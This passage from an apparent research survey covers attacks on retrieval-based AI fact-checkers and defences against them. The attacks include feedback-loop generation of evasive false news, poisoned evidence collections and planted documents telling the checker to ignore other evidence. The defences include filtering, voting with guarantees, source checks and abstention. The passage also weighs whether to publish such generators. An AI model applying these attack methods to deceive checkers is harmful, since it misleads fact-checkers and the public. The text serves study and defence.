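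Some of what the checkers learned seems superficial. The checker trained against Phi scored 68.4% on the Duke stories without retrieval, although it had no information about the events. It may have relied on style or length, since the Duke team's false stories tend to be longer than the true ones. It scored 61.2% without retrieval on GPT-5.3's stories.

All the news came from one dataset because, according to Ma and colleagues, few others combine recent true and false stories with a matching news collection to search. The language models they used for comparison were also small, so the results don't show that a trained DeBERTa would beat a leading 2026 model with search. The AUC-ROC figures don't show how often the checker would reject true articles from honest publishers.

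### When the evidence barely resembles the article

Retrieval might help a trained checker only because the search finds a near-copy of the article, so that any difference reveals the falsehood. To test this, Ma and colleagues sorted the articles by their ROUGE-L score against the most similar of their three retrieved passages. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical wording.

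| Highest overlap with a passage | AUC-ROC without retrieval | AUC-ROC with retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 60.92 | 60.88 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 60.12 | 69.52 | 9.40 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 52.68 | 63.15 | 10.47 |
| 0.75 and above | 54.59 | 65.39 | 10.80 |

Retrieval did not help when the retrieved passages barely resembled the article. A story that only Marrowby's local paper had covered would probably have this problem if the collection didn't include that paper, and training the checker would not supply the missing evidence.

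In the other three groups, the gain was 9 to 11 points. Near-copies helped barely more than loosely similar reports, so Ma and colleagues conclude that the checker actually compares the article with the evidence.

Another factor may be involved, because every score in the table is below the 74% to 76% that *RADAR* reached on the whole test set. Scoring each group separately leaves out comparisons between articles with high and low overlap. If true articles match other outlets' reports more closely than altered ones do, a checker could use overlap to tell them apart without processing the meaning of either text. The numbers of true and false articles in each group would help to show whether this is the case.

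### What counts as a test of a defence

*RADAR* trains its checker on genuine evidence, so it offers no particular protection against forged council minutes. *RAGuard* (2026) applies adversarial training to the retriever instead, to stop planted passages from outranking the correct one. It assumes that the collection contains a correct document, which is often untrue for breaking news.

In their survey, Wei and colleagues list several defences against fabricated evidence and against poisoning aimed at a particular claim. They found none in the misinformation literature for attacks on the retrieval step itself, such as planted documents that push relevant evidence out of the results.

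Many published defences have been tested only against existing attacks. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) adopts a stricter standard from security research, under which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. By that standard, success against older attacks does not show that a defence works. One of the three layers in TriShieldRAG's own defence looked for a surface pattern in planted text and failed once the attacker left out the telltale string.

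### Filtering out suspicious passages

The most direct defence is to remove planted passages before they reach the checker. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) proposes GLAD, a filter for fluent planted text, which earlier filters often miss. GLAD retrieves 20 sentences and passes the 10 it ranks least suspicious to the checker.

GLAD first measures how well each sentence fits in with the others:

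coherence(i) = (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

Here k is the number of retrieved sentences, vᵢ is the vector of sentence i, and cos is the similarity of two vectors. A sentence unlike the rest gets a low coherence score. The second measure groups sentences by shared words and penalises sentences that are in small groups or far from the largest group. GLAD rescales both measures and gives them equal weight.

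Qazi and colleagues tested it on RAWFC, which has three truth labels, and LIAR-RAW, which has six. A language model wrote five misleading sentences for each training claim. The misleading sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence sentences in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW. The table gives F1 averaged over five runs and includes results for TrustRAG, an earlier filter that splits the passages into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

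| Collection and retriever | No planted text | Planted text, no filter | TrustRAG | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.201 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.226 | 0.239 |

On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the lost performance. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, although discarding 10 of the 20 sentences at random would remove half of them.

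The planted sentences were only in the evidence used to train the checker, and the test evidence was clean. The results therefore show that GLAD can protect a checker that learns from a contaminated collection, but the experiment didn't measure how well it would catch forged minutes during a live check.

GLAD lowered F1 on clean evidence by at most 0.012, less than the variation between runs. It still discards many honest sentences. *GuardRAG* (2026) calls the share of honest documents that a filter removes the clean filtering rate. If 6 of 20 sentences are planted and GLAD removes 10 sentences, 4 of them planted, it also loses 6 of the 14 honest ones, a clean filtering rate of 43%. The checkers in this test evidently coped with the loss, but in a story with less coverage, the discarded sentence could be the only one that contains the answer. For example, Marrowby's real minutes might look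 like an outlier next to a dozen news reports copied from one another.

Qazi and colleagues didn't test GLAD against an adversary who knew about it, and they call this the most pressing next step. Such an adversary could imitate the vocabulary of the genuine reports. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested its filter against planted texts that GPT-4 or human annotators had reworded to avoid detection, and the filter remained highly effective. But general rewording is a fairly mild test, since it doesn't search for the wording most likely to get past a particular filter.

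### Asking where the evidence comes from

A well-written forgery may be impossible to recognise from its text. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that AI agents should check documents as a careful researcher would, by looking for other evidence and investigating the source. For the forged minutes, this could mean finding out who runs the website and looking for the same meeting in the council's own archive. The other evidence must also be independent, since misleading documents from different outlets often cluster.

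Schlichtkrull recommends consulting published fact-checks too, since label leakage is a problem in tests but not in actual use.

The experiment in the paper covered 19 models and 60 fictional scenarios, from charity fraud to politics. In each scenario, a model had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Some versions added a sentence refuting the document, a critical background check on its source, or both. The table shows how often the models passed the document on:

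| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 | 87.7% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

The source warning worked better than the refutation for every model. However, Schlichtkrull gave the models both, so they didn't have to find either. A real checker might find nothing about an obscure website, or might find a flattering profile that the attacker had planted. The experiment didn't test planted profiles, though Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers could contaminate the sources a fact-checker relies on.

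Every document in the test was misleading, so the results don't show whether background checks make a fact-checker less accurate on honest documents. The checks could also put small or new outlets at a disadvantage because little has been written about them. Background checks require extra searches, and Schlichtkrull suggests saving them for claims where the stakes or doubts are high.

### Limiting the influence of one passage

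Another approach accepts that some planted text will get through and limits how much any one passage can change the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer separately from each retrieved passage and then combine the answers. When the possible answers are fixed, as with a verdict, this becomes a majority vote, and the result is guaranteed if

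A > B + m

A is the number of genuine passages that favour the leading answer, B is the number that favour the runner-up, and m is the number of planted passages. Suppose a checker reads nine genuine passages and one planted passage. If five genuine passages refute the claim, two support it and two are silent, the planted passage can only raise the vote for "supported" from two to three. If three refute it and two support it, the planted passage is enough to produce a tie.

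The guarantee holds whatever the planted passage contains and wherever it ranks, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. Llama 2 7B (2023) correctly answered 79% of 100 multiple-choice questions about recent news with an ordinary search and 78% with the vote. For 69% of the questions, no single planted passage among the ten could have made the answer wrong.

For free-text answers, the method combines keywords or word probabilities instead of votes. This lowered the guaranteed share to between 26% and 38%, depending on the model and the questions. When no passages were planted, accuracy usually changed little but fell by 7 points in one case, and answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Reading passages in groups of three removed that loss but weakened the guarantee, because one planted passage can then spoil a whole group.

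The guaranteed share falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted. As the ADMIT results also suggest, a vote needs enough genuine passages that each settle the question on their own, and a checker can't count on finding them for local or breaking news. Reading passages separately also works less well when the answer depends on combining two documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method that also aims for provable limits, plants only one text among eight in its default test.

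Procedures that merely examine the evidence more elaborately offer no such limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave four checking methods the same three documents for each of 638 claims and replaced some with genuine-looking reports in which they had altered important facts. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right one of six labels:

| Method | None replaced | One | Two | All three |
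|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgement | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Arguments for and against (RAFTS) | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Splitting into separate facts (SAFE) | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Assessment in stages (STEEL) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

With one altered document, the direct judgement did best. Counting only exact labels as correct exaggerates how far RAFTS fell, because many of its answers were only slightly off. On a scale that gives partial credit for nearby labels, RAFTS fell from 82.5 to 61.4 out of 100. The direct judgement fell from 77.2 to 69.8, so it still scored higher than RAFTS after the alteration.

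No method was best against every kind of planted text. When the planted documents contained instructions to ignore the other evidence, STEEL's accuracy barely changed with one or two of them and was still 42.8% with three, while the accuracy of the direct judgement fell to 1.9%. Wang and colleagues didn't tailor the planted documents to each method, so an attacker who knew which method was in use might reduce accuracy further. The more elaborate methods also used more tokens on evidence without planted documents. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a direct judgement used about 2,000 tokens per correct verdict, compared with 2,900 for STEEL and 8,400 for SAFE.

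### Declining to give a verdict

Some errors arise because the retrieved documents are on the right topic but don't contain the deciding fact. A checker can avoid these errors by giving no verdict when the evidence is insufficient. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) proposes a method for deciding when to answer. A small model classifies each passage as supporting a proposed answer, refuting it or doing neither. A second step estimates the probability that the passages together support the answer, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and disagreement. The system answers only if the result is above a threshold.

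The trade-off is between coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that the evidence doesn't support. Qiu and colleagues tested the system on questions that require several facts, some with a necessary fact removed. At 30% coverage, its risk was 16.4%, compared with 25.9% for a method that averages the judgements on individual passages. At 70% coverage, the two methods had about the same risk, at 54.6% and 53.5% respectively.

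The lack of improvement at 70% is not very informative about the method. The figures suggest that only about a third of the proposed answers had sufficient evidence, so even a perfect system that had to answer 70% of the questions would lack sufficient evidence for about half of its answers. The comparison at 30% is more useful. Out of 100 questions, the system would answer 30, about 25 of them with sufficient evidence, and decline to answer roughly 8 others that also had sufficient evidence. For a fact-checker, this would mean leaving some claims undecided even when the inputs were honest and the retrieved documents contained the answer.

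The method may not carry over to other material. On HaluBench, a benchmark for detecting unsupported answers, its F1 for such answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o.

Qiu and colleagues didn't test the method against an adversary. It would probably offer little protection against a planted passage that states the false answer outright, since the evidence would then appear sufficient. An adversary who knew how the method worked could also exploit its treatment of unresolved conflict as insufficient evidence. For example, forged minutes that contradicted the real ones might stop a checker from confirming a true report about Marrowby's budget.

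## Whether to publish the generators

Chen and colleagues at Duke put the code and data for their false stories online, which allowed Ma and colleagues to test *RADAR* on those stories. Someone who wants to get a false story past a fact-checker can download the same files. The code also accepts other date ranges, so that person could use it to falsify new stories as easily as the news of March 2024. Researchers who build such generators have to decide how much to publish, usually with little evidence about who would use the material.

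### What a team can release

"Publishing the generator" can mean any of several things, which differ in whom they help and for how long.

| What the team releases | What a defender gains | What a propagandist gains | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding | Knows which weakness to look for | Sometimes all that is needed | Until checkers improve |
| The method | Can build the same test for another checker | Can build the same attack | Until checkers improve |
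| Prompts and code | Can repeat the test exactly and on fresh news | Saves the work of rebuilding it | As long as suitable models are available |
| Generated items | A common test set and training examples | Finished falsehoods, mostly about old events | Until the news is old |
| Trained generator weights | Can study the generator or retrain it as a detector | A generator with no provider to refuse or keep logs | Until better models are public |
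| Trained checker weights | A working defence | An opponent to practise against in private | Until the defender retrains |

The generated items lose their value fastest, both to propagandists and to people testing fact-checkers. A false version of a news story from March 2024 is of little use to a propagandist now, and it is a poor test for a model that has since learned about the events in training. The code keeps its value because it can produce a false version of any true story.

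Researchers tend to treat the code as the sensitive part, but their papers often describe most of what it does. Chen et al., Leite et al. and Cen et al. all print their prompts in appendices. With the prompts and a description of the procedure, a competent programmer could probably rebuild any of the three systems in days. Leite et al. also found that vague wording harms both the fact-checker's search and its verdict, a weakness anyone could exploit without rebuilding a system.

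A generator is also more useful to a propagandist if it preserves a particular message. The Duke loop may not, because it can replace one error with another that is harder to catch. In the Iranian election story, it ended with a wrong weekday, which has no propaganda value, and a false cause for the protests, which might have some. A generator that starts from a chosen falsehood and rewords it until a checker accepts it is much closer to what a propagandist needs. On this measure, publishing *DECEIVE-AFC* and the persuasion attacks calls for more caution than publishing the Duke loop.

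### How the authors justified their choices

Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that others could use their method to write more deceptive misinformation. They give two main reasons for releasing the code and data anyway. One is that detectors need to prepare for such attacks, for which they cite the paper on Grover, the 2019 news generator. The other is that checkers with high-quality retrieval can counter the stories effectively.

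The second reason is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4o with Google reached an AUC-ROC of 86.1% on the last-round stories, so it still ranked a false story above a true one in about one of every seven pairs. The generator had also never received feedback from the Google-backed checker. The result is reassuring about an adversary who practises against one search system and attacks another, but an adversary with the released code can choose which system to practise against.

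Leite and colleagues released their attack code under the open-source MIT licence. They argue that exposing the weakness lets others build defences, and that earlier research on propaganda had already documented every persuasion technique they used. The techniques are not new, but the paper also ranks them by how well they fool a checker, which a propagandist could not have learned from the earlier research. Leite and colleagues intend the code for defensive research, but the licence legally allows anyone to use and modify it for any purpose.

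Ma and colleagues describe a "clear dual-use risk" in *RADAR*, because the feedback that makes the generator a good training partner also makes it better at deceiving. They don't advocate using the generator to create content, and they encourage rate limits, logging and human review for any adversarial testing. Developers can enforce those safeguards only on servers they control. *RADAR*'s generators are small open models that fit on ordinary research hardware, so other people could run copies without the safeguards.

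*DECEIVE-AFC* shows that rate limits on the checker's side wouldn't stop every attack either. Ou and colleagues developed their rewrites on a stand-in and submitted only the finished versions to the target checkers. An operator watching for a user who submits many variants of one claim would have seen nothing unusual. In their impact statement, they say that the techniques could be misused to sabotage deployed systems, and stress that they evaluated all examples only in controlled experiments. That addresses whether the experiments themselves did harm, but not what readers might do with the strategies the paper describes.

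Cen and colleagues have the easiest case for publishing, since *AtomEval* measures attacks and doesn't search for better ones. They posted nothing on public platforms, targeted no real users and did not optimise for persuasion. They ask that any released code, prompts or examples be documented as intended for robustness evaluation. Even a validity check can help attackers, though, since the one in *DECEIVE-AFC* made the attack more effective.

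None of the five statements estimates how much the release would add to what an attacker could already do. Leite and colleagues come closest with their point about documented techniques.

### The precedents of GPT-2 and Grover

The argument that Chen and colleagues cite goes back to 2019, when two teams had to decide what to do with language models that could write passable news. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company explains that it was worried about fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, then versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion, finishing nine months after the announcement.

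OpenAI says it eventually released the largest model because it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far", learned about beneficial uses, worked with outside partners, and discussed publication norms with people in other fields. The evidence on misuse is hard to interpret because propagandists have reason to hide their use of a language model, and the most capable version was not yet public while OpenAI was looking for misuse.

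The University of Washington team behind Grover went further from the start. It published the code and the smaller models, and gave the largest, Grover-Mega, to more than 30 research teams that had applied for it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, set out three reasons in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019):

- The danger was limited for the time being. Grover's articles were still easy to detect, and an adversary would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message.
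- Others could easily build the same thing. Training Grover-Mega cost about $35,000, so a serious adversary could afford a larger model.
- Research on defences needed the actual weights, partly because a generator can be retrained as a detector.

The third reason rests on Grover's success at recognising its own articles. Zellers and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of the same model as the detector, saved after 700,000 training steps, while the generator had trained for 800,000. This strongly favours the defender, who has a near-copy of the attacker's model. The second reason weakens the third somewhat, because an adversary who trains a private model doesn't provide a near-copy. However, Zellers reports in The Gradient that Grover also recognised 96% of articles by GPT-2 without having trained on any, so the advantage extended to at least one other generator.

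The argument carries over only partly to tests of fact-checkers. Grover's detector recognised machine-written text, whether or not the text was accurate. A retrieval-augmented checker has to find out whether a statement is true, and having the generator doesn't help it find evidence such as council minutes. Chen and colleagues also had no weights to release, since their generator was GPT-4o with instructions. They could offer defenders difficult examples and a way to make more. *RADAR* shows that at least one team made good use of them.

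Both 2019 teams eventually released everything. The Washington team dropped its restrictions on Grover-Mega after several months, when other large models had become public and it saw little further harm in release. Neither case shows whether the delay prevented any damage, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

### When publication favours the defence

Computer security researchers have long published the flaws they find, typically after telling the vendor and waiting for a fix. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine whether the reasoning behind this practice holds for AI research. Publication can help some people misuse a technology and help others protect against misuse. In their framework, which effect is larger depends partly on whether adequate defenses are possible and whether attackers would have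 discovered the knowledge anyway.

The second factor favours publishing the general method, because an adversary with some technical skill would probably have had the same idea. The Duke loop adapts a 2023 technique in which a language model criticises and improves its own answers, and applying it to a fact-checker was a fairly small step. Within about two years, at least four other teams had published loops in which a generator learns from a checker's response.

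The first factor is less favourable. A vendor can often repair a software flaw with one update that reaches most users, but there is no comparable fix for a checker that accepts vague claims. Its developer might retrain it, improve the search, or make it decline to judge claims more often, and each change can create new errors. If the weakness lies in how people read news, there may be nothing to update, and Shevlane and Dafoe regard such social weaknesses as particularly hard to patch.

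The literature gives some support to the worry that defences lag behind attacks. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues list eight kinds of attack on a checker's evidence, along with published defences for each. For five of them, including poisoning that works across many topics, they found no defence in misinformation research aimed at the attack. Defences from general security research may still work against some of these, and companies may have unpublished protections. But a researcher who publishes an attack of one of these five kinds can't assume that someone already has a defence against it.

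Zellers argued in 2019 that the field needed norms that encourage full reproducibility but discourage releasing attacks prematurely without defences. Recent papers meet that standard unevenly. *RADAR* comes with a trained defence. Ou and colleagues suggest fine-tuning checkers on adversarial claims and adding checks on how the system interprets a claim and searches for evidence, but they test neither. Leite and colleagues leave defences to future work and note that adversarial training isn't guaranteed to restore robustness.

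If publication had to wait for a finished defence, developers would go on deploying checkers without knowing about the weakness, and other teams, who might have found a remedy sooner, could not start looking. A more modest requirement is that the authors try the obvious defences and report how well they work. Readers would then know whether the problem has an easy solution.

Releasing defensive tools can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that an adversary can use a published detector to train a generator that evades it. A trained checker such as *RADAR*'s would let someone practise evading it without limit and without leaving a trace. Developers could keep the weights private and publish only the training method, but then small fact-checking organisations that can't train their own checker would lose the benefit.

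### Does a public generator add to the risk?

The most common defence of release is that capable language models are already public, so a generator for testing adds little. This argument is convincing for the writing itself. Leite and colleagues needed only an open model with 7 billion parameters to generate their persuasive claims, and the generators in *RADAR* have about 4 billion parameters. Anyone can download such models and run them without supervision.

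Refusals by commercial models have not been much of an obstacle either. GPT-4o wrote the Duke stories, and GPT-5.3 Instant wrote a set for *RADAR* in 2026. Wang and colleagues found very few refusals when they reviewed GPT-5 mini's articles for their collection. Wei and colleagues cite work showing that users can get around models' safeguards to make them write harmful misinformation. These results show that a patient adversary can get the kind of text that fools checkers. Safeguards may still be of some use, because someone asking for open propaganda may meet more refusals than researchers who ask for small changes to ordinary news.

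The feedback loop may add something, because repeated feedback made the Duke stories much harder to detect, and a person who only asked a chatbot for a false story would not get that improvement. Publishing the code mainly saves such a person the work of designing and programming the loop. The running cost is no barrier, since a single story involves 48 candidates and six searches, plus comparisons that keep the test valid, and a propagandist could skip most of those comparisons by reading the result.

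The saved work matters most to people with few resources. A state agency can write its own loop, and so can a large platform testing its checker. A small fraud operation might not bother, and a fact-checking organisation with one programmer might not be able to. If rebuilding becomes easier for everyone, the risk from releasing the code shrinks, but so does the benefit. The argument that "it is all public anyway" is therefore a reason to think the decision matters less, but only a weak reason to release the code.

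Writing does not seem to have been the main difficulty for known influence operations. The Pravda network published millions of articles in 2024 without needing to optimise each one against a checker. OpenAI's threat reports from 2025 describe several operations that used ChatGPT to write posts, comments and articles, most of which attracted little genuine engagement. The security company Recorded Future reported in the same year that the Russian network CopyCop was running its own modified versions of Meta's open Llama 3 models. A provider cannot refuse or log requests from an operation that hosts its own models, and such an operation presumably has the skill to build a feedback loop if it wants one.

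Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued more broadly in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. In their view, people who want misinformation can already find plenty, so a larger supply changes little. They also argued that better quality would not matter much, because crude falsehoods already serve their purpose, and that there is little evidence that personalised falsehoods would be much more persuasive.

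Their argument applies better to ordinary generators than to those built to evade a checker. If a platform uses an automated checker to decide which posts to label or show to fewer people, a story that passes reaches a larger audience. The generator then affects both the supply of false news and its distribution, which they treat as the real constraint. How much this matters depends on how far platforms let such checkers act without a human. At most fact-checking organisations, a journalist makes the final decision and the checker doesn't publish anything, so its mistakes waste time and may lower a claim's priority.

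The evidence therefore suggests that publishing a method adds little risk, though this is less certain for ready-to-run code aimed at a checker in use. Most of the evidence comes from operations that had no strong checkers to evade. If automated checking became common, adversaries would have more reason to use these tools.

### Options between full release and secrecy

**Vetted access.** The Washington team checked every applicant for Grover-Mega. Zellers acknowledged that the vetting took a lot of time and that the team had made up the rules by itself, so the next group might choose quite different ones. He suggested that reviewers or members of the research community could vote on whether to release a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access. The board's main advantage is independence, because auditors who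 depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. The same problem could arise if the operator of a commercial fact-checker chose who could test it.

A review board makes sense for a few very capable models, but it is hard to imagine one vetting every paper that attacks a fact-checker, particularly when the generator is a prompt for a model anyone can use.

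**Delayed or staged release.** Delay helps only if someone uses the time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, sometimes years. It also describes how Stability AI's staged release of the image generator Stable Diffusion failed. The company first offered the model through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

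Delaying publication of an attack on a particular commercial checker lets the operator work on the problem before the details are public. When many checkers share a weakness, there is no single company to notify. Authors could still publish the finding at once and hold back the code for a few months, although this achieves little if the prompts are in the appendix.

The team could keep the generator on its own server and let developers submit checkers for testing. Zellers rejected a similar idea for Grover because a restricted interface would either fail to stop misuse or hamper research into defences. The objection has less force here, because a developer testing a checker's robustness needs a score and some examples of its errors, not the generator's weights. Someone could still pose as a developer to collect false stories or practise evasion, since whoever runs the checker sees every item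 sent to it. But they would get a batch of items rather than a tool for making more, and the server could log and limit requests, as Ma and colleagues recommend.

A false story tests a fact-checker best when the event is recent, which is also when the story could do the most harm if it spread. A team could publish its scores but keep the stories private until the news is old. Other researchers would then have to wait to check the results in full, unless the team gave a second group early access.

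Researchers who have the code would still eventually need the original stories. Leite and colleagues avoided closed models because companies withdraw them or change them without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Someone who runs the Duke code with a different generator will get different stories, so an exact comparison requires the originals.

Several experiments have used invented people, companies or organisations, so that no real person appears in a falsehood. But the web contains nothing about them, so the researcher has to write the evidence as well, and the experiment reveals little about how well a checker works with live search. Chen and colleagues prefer real events, and warn that wholly invented scenarios might also spread harmful misinformation. That risk seems small for a story about a library in a fictional town, but larger for one about an invented epidemic.

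Releasing the false stories in labelled files that search engines can't read helps prevent accidental harm. If the stories are in a plain text file in a public repository, a search engine may index them without their labels, and a checker may then retrieve them as evidence. If the search engine indexes both, the labels can leak into later tests. The stories can also end up in the training data of new models.

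The team can publish the false items in an encrypted archive with the password printed next to it. Researchers can open the archive, but automated crawlers generally won't. The team can also put a sentence in every item stating that it is false, which the test software removes before the checker sees it. A label in a separate column would be lost when someone copies the text. These steps won't stop a determined propagandist, but they take almost no effort and make accidental spread, the more likely problem, less likely.

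For most work, a reasonable default is to publish the finding, method and validity checks in full, and to release the items in a protected archive once the news is old. Code that runs against a named commercial service is the hardest part to justify releasing immediately, because it helps attackers right away and most defenders can't change the service.

### Real people and live services

The Duke stories are false versions of real news reports, so they make false statements about real people. One example in the paper adds an invented detail to a politician's public offer to debate an opponent. The last version of the Iranian story removes Mahsa Amini's death from the account of the protests that followed it. In their ethics statement, Chen and colleagues point out that the stories don't usually contain propaganda or hate speech, but they don't discuss the people named in the stories.

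The risk to any one person is probably small while the stories stay in a labelled dataset. It grows as the stories become more plausible, and the loop makes them more plausible. People may repeat a slightly wrong account of what a politician said in good faith, whereas an absurd claim about the politician does limited damage. Private individuals are more exposed than politicians because little else has been written about them, and a correction may never appear. A team could exclude stories about crimes, health and private citizens before generation begins, or replace the names after the experiment and before release. If the names are replaced, those items can't be replicated exactly because the search would return different documents.

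Tests on live services raise separate questions. *DECEIVE-AFC* developed its rewrites against a stand-in instead of its three targets, but the stand-in was itself a commercial model that searched the live web. With 1,642 claims and up to ten rounds each, it could have received more than 16,000 requests. Bethany and colleagues attacked Perplexity's Sonar model directly, with at most ten queries per claim. Such requests cost the operator little if the researcher pays for them, but they become a problem if they slow the service for others, or if the operator stores the submitted claims and later shows them to users or trains on them.

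Planting false pages on the open web would be much harder to defend, because other people could find and believe them, and the researcher could not recall the copies. The poisoning experiments on fact-checkers avoided this by adding the false text to private copies of a document collection. This leaves some uncertainty about whether the attacks would work on the real web, but avoiding the harm seems worth it.

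### Rules and law

Conferences leave most of these decisions to authors. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which organises the field's main conferences and published the Duke paper in 2025, has adopted the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Authors also fill in a checklist that covers whether they discuss potential risks, which licences apply to their material, and whether their data name or identify individuals. These questions are relevant to every problem above, but authors can answer them in a few sentences, and the checklist has no criteria for deciding when an attack is too dangerous to release.

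OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 usage policies forbade using their models to deceive people or run influence operations. A researcher who generates false stories for a closed test deceives nobody, but someone who posts the published code's output would break these rules. The companies can act against that person only if the generator runs on their service.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Anyone who uses such a system to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February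 2027 to comply with the marking duty, so anyone relying on the original date should check the amended text.

The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and a labelled test set in a repository is hardly meant to inform the public, so the disclosure duty would seldom affect the researchers themselves. An open-source licence alone does not exempt a generator, however, because the Act's exception for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to those covered by Article 50. A company that turned a published generator into a product for European customers would have to mark its output, and a website that posted the stories as news would have to disclose their origin. Propagandists who intend to deceive are unlikely to comply with either requirement.
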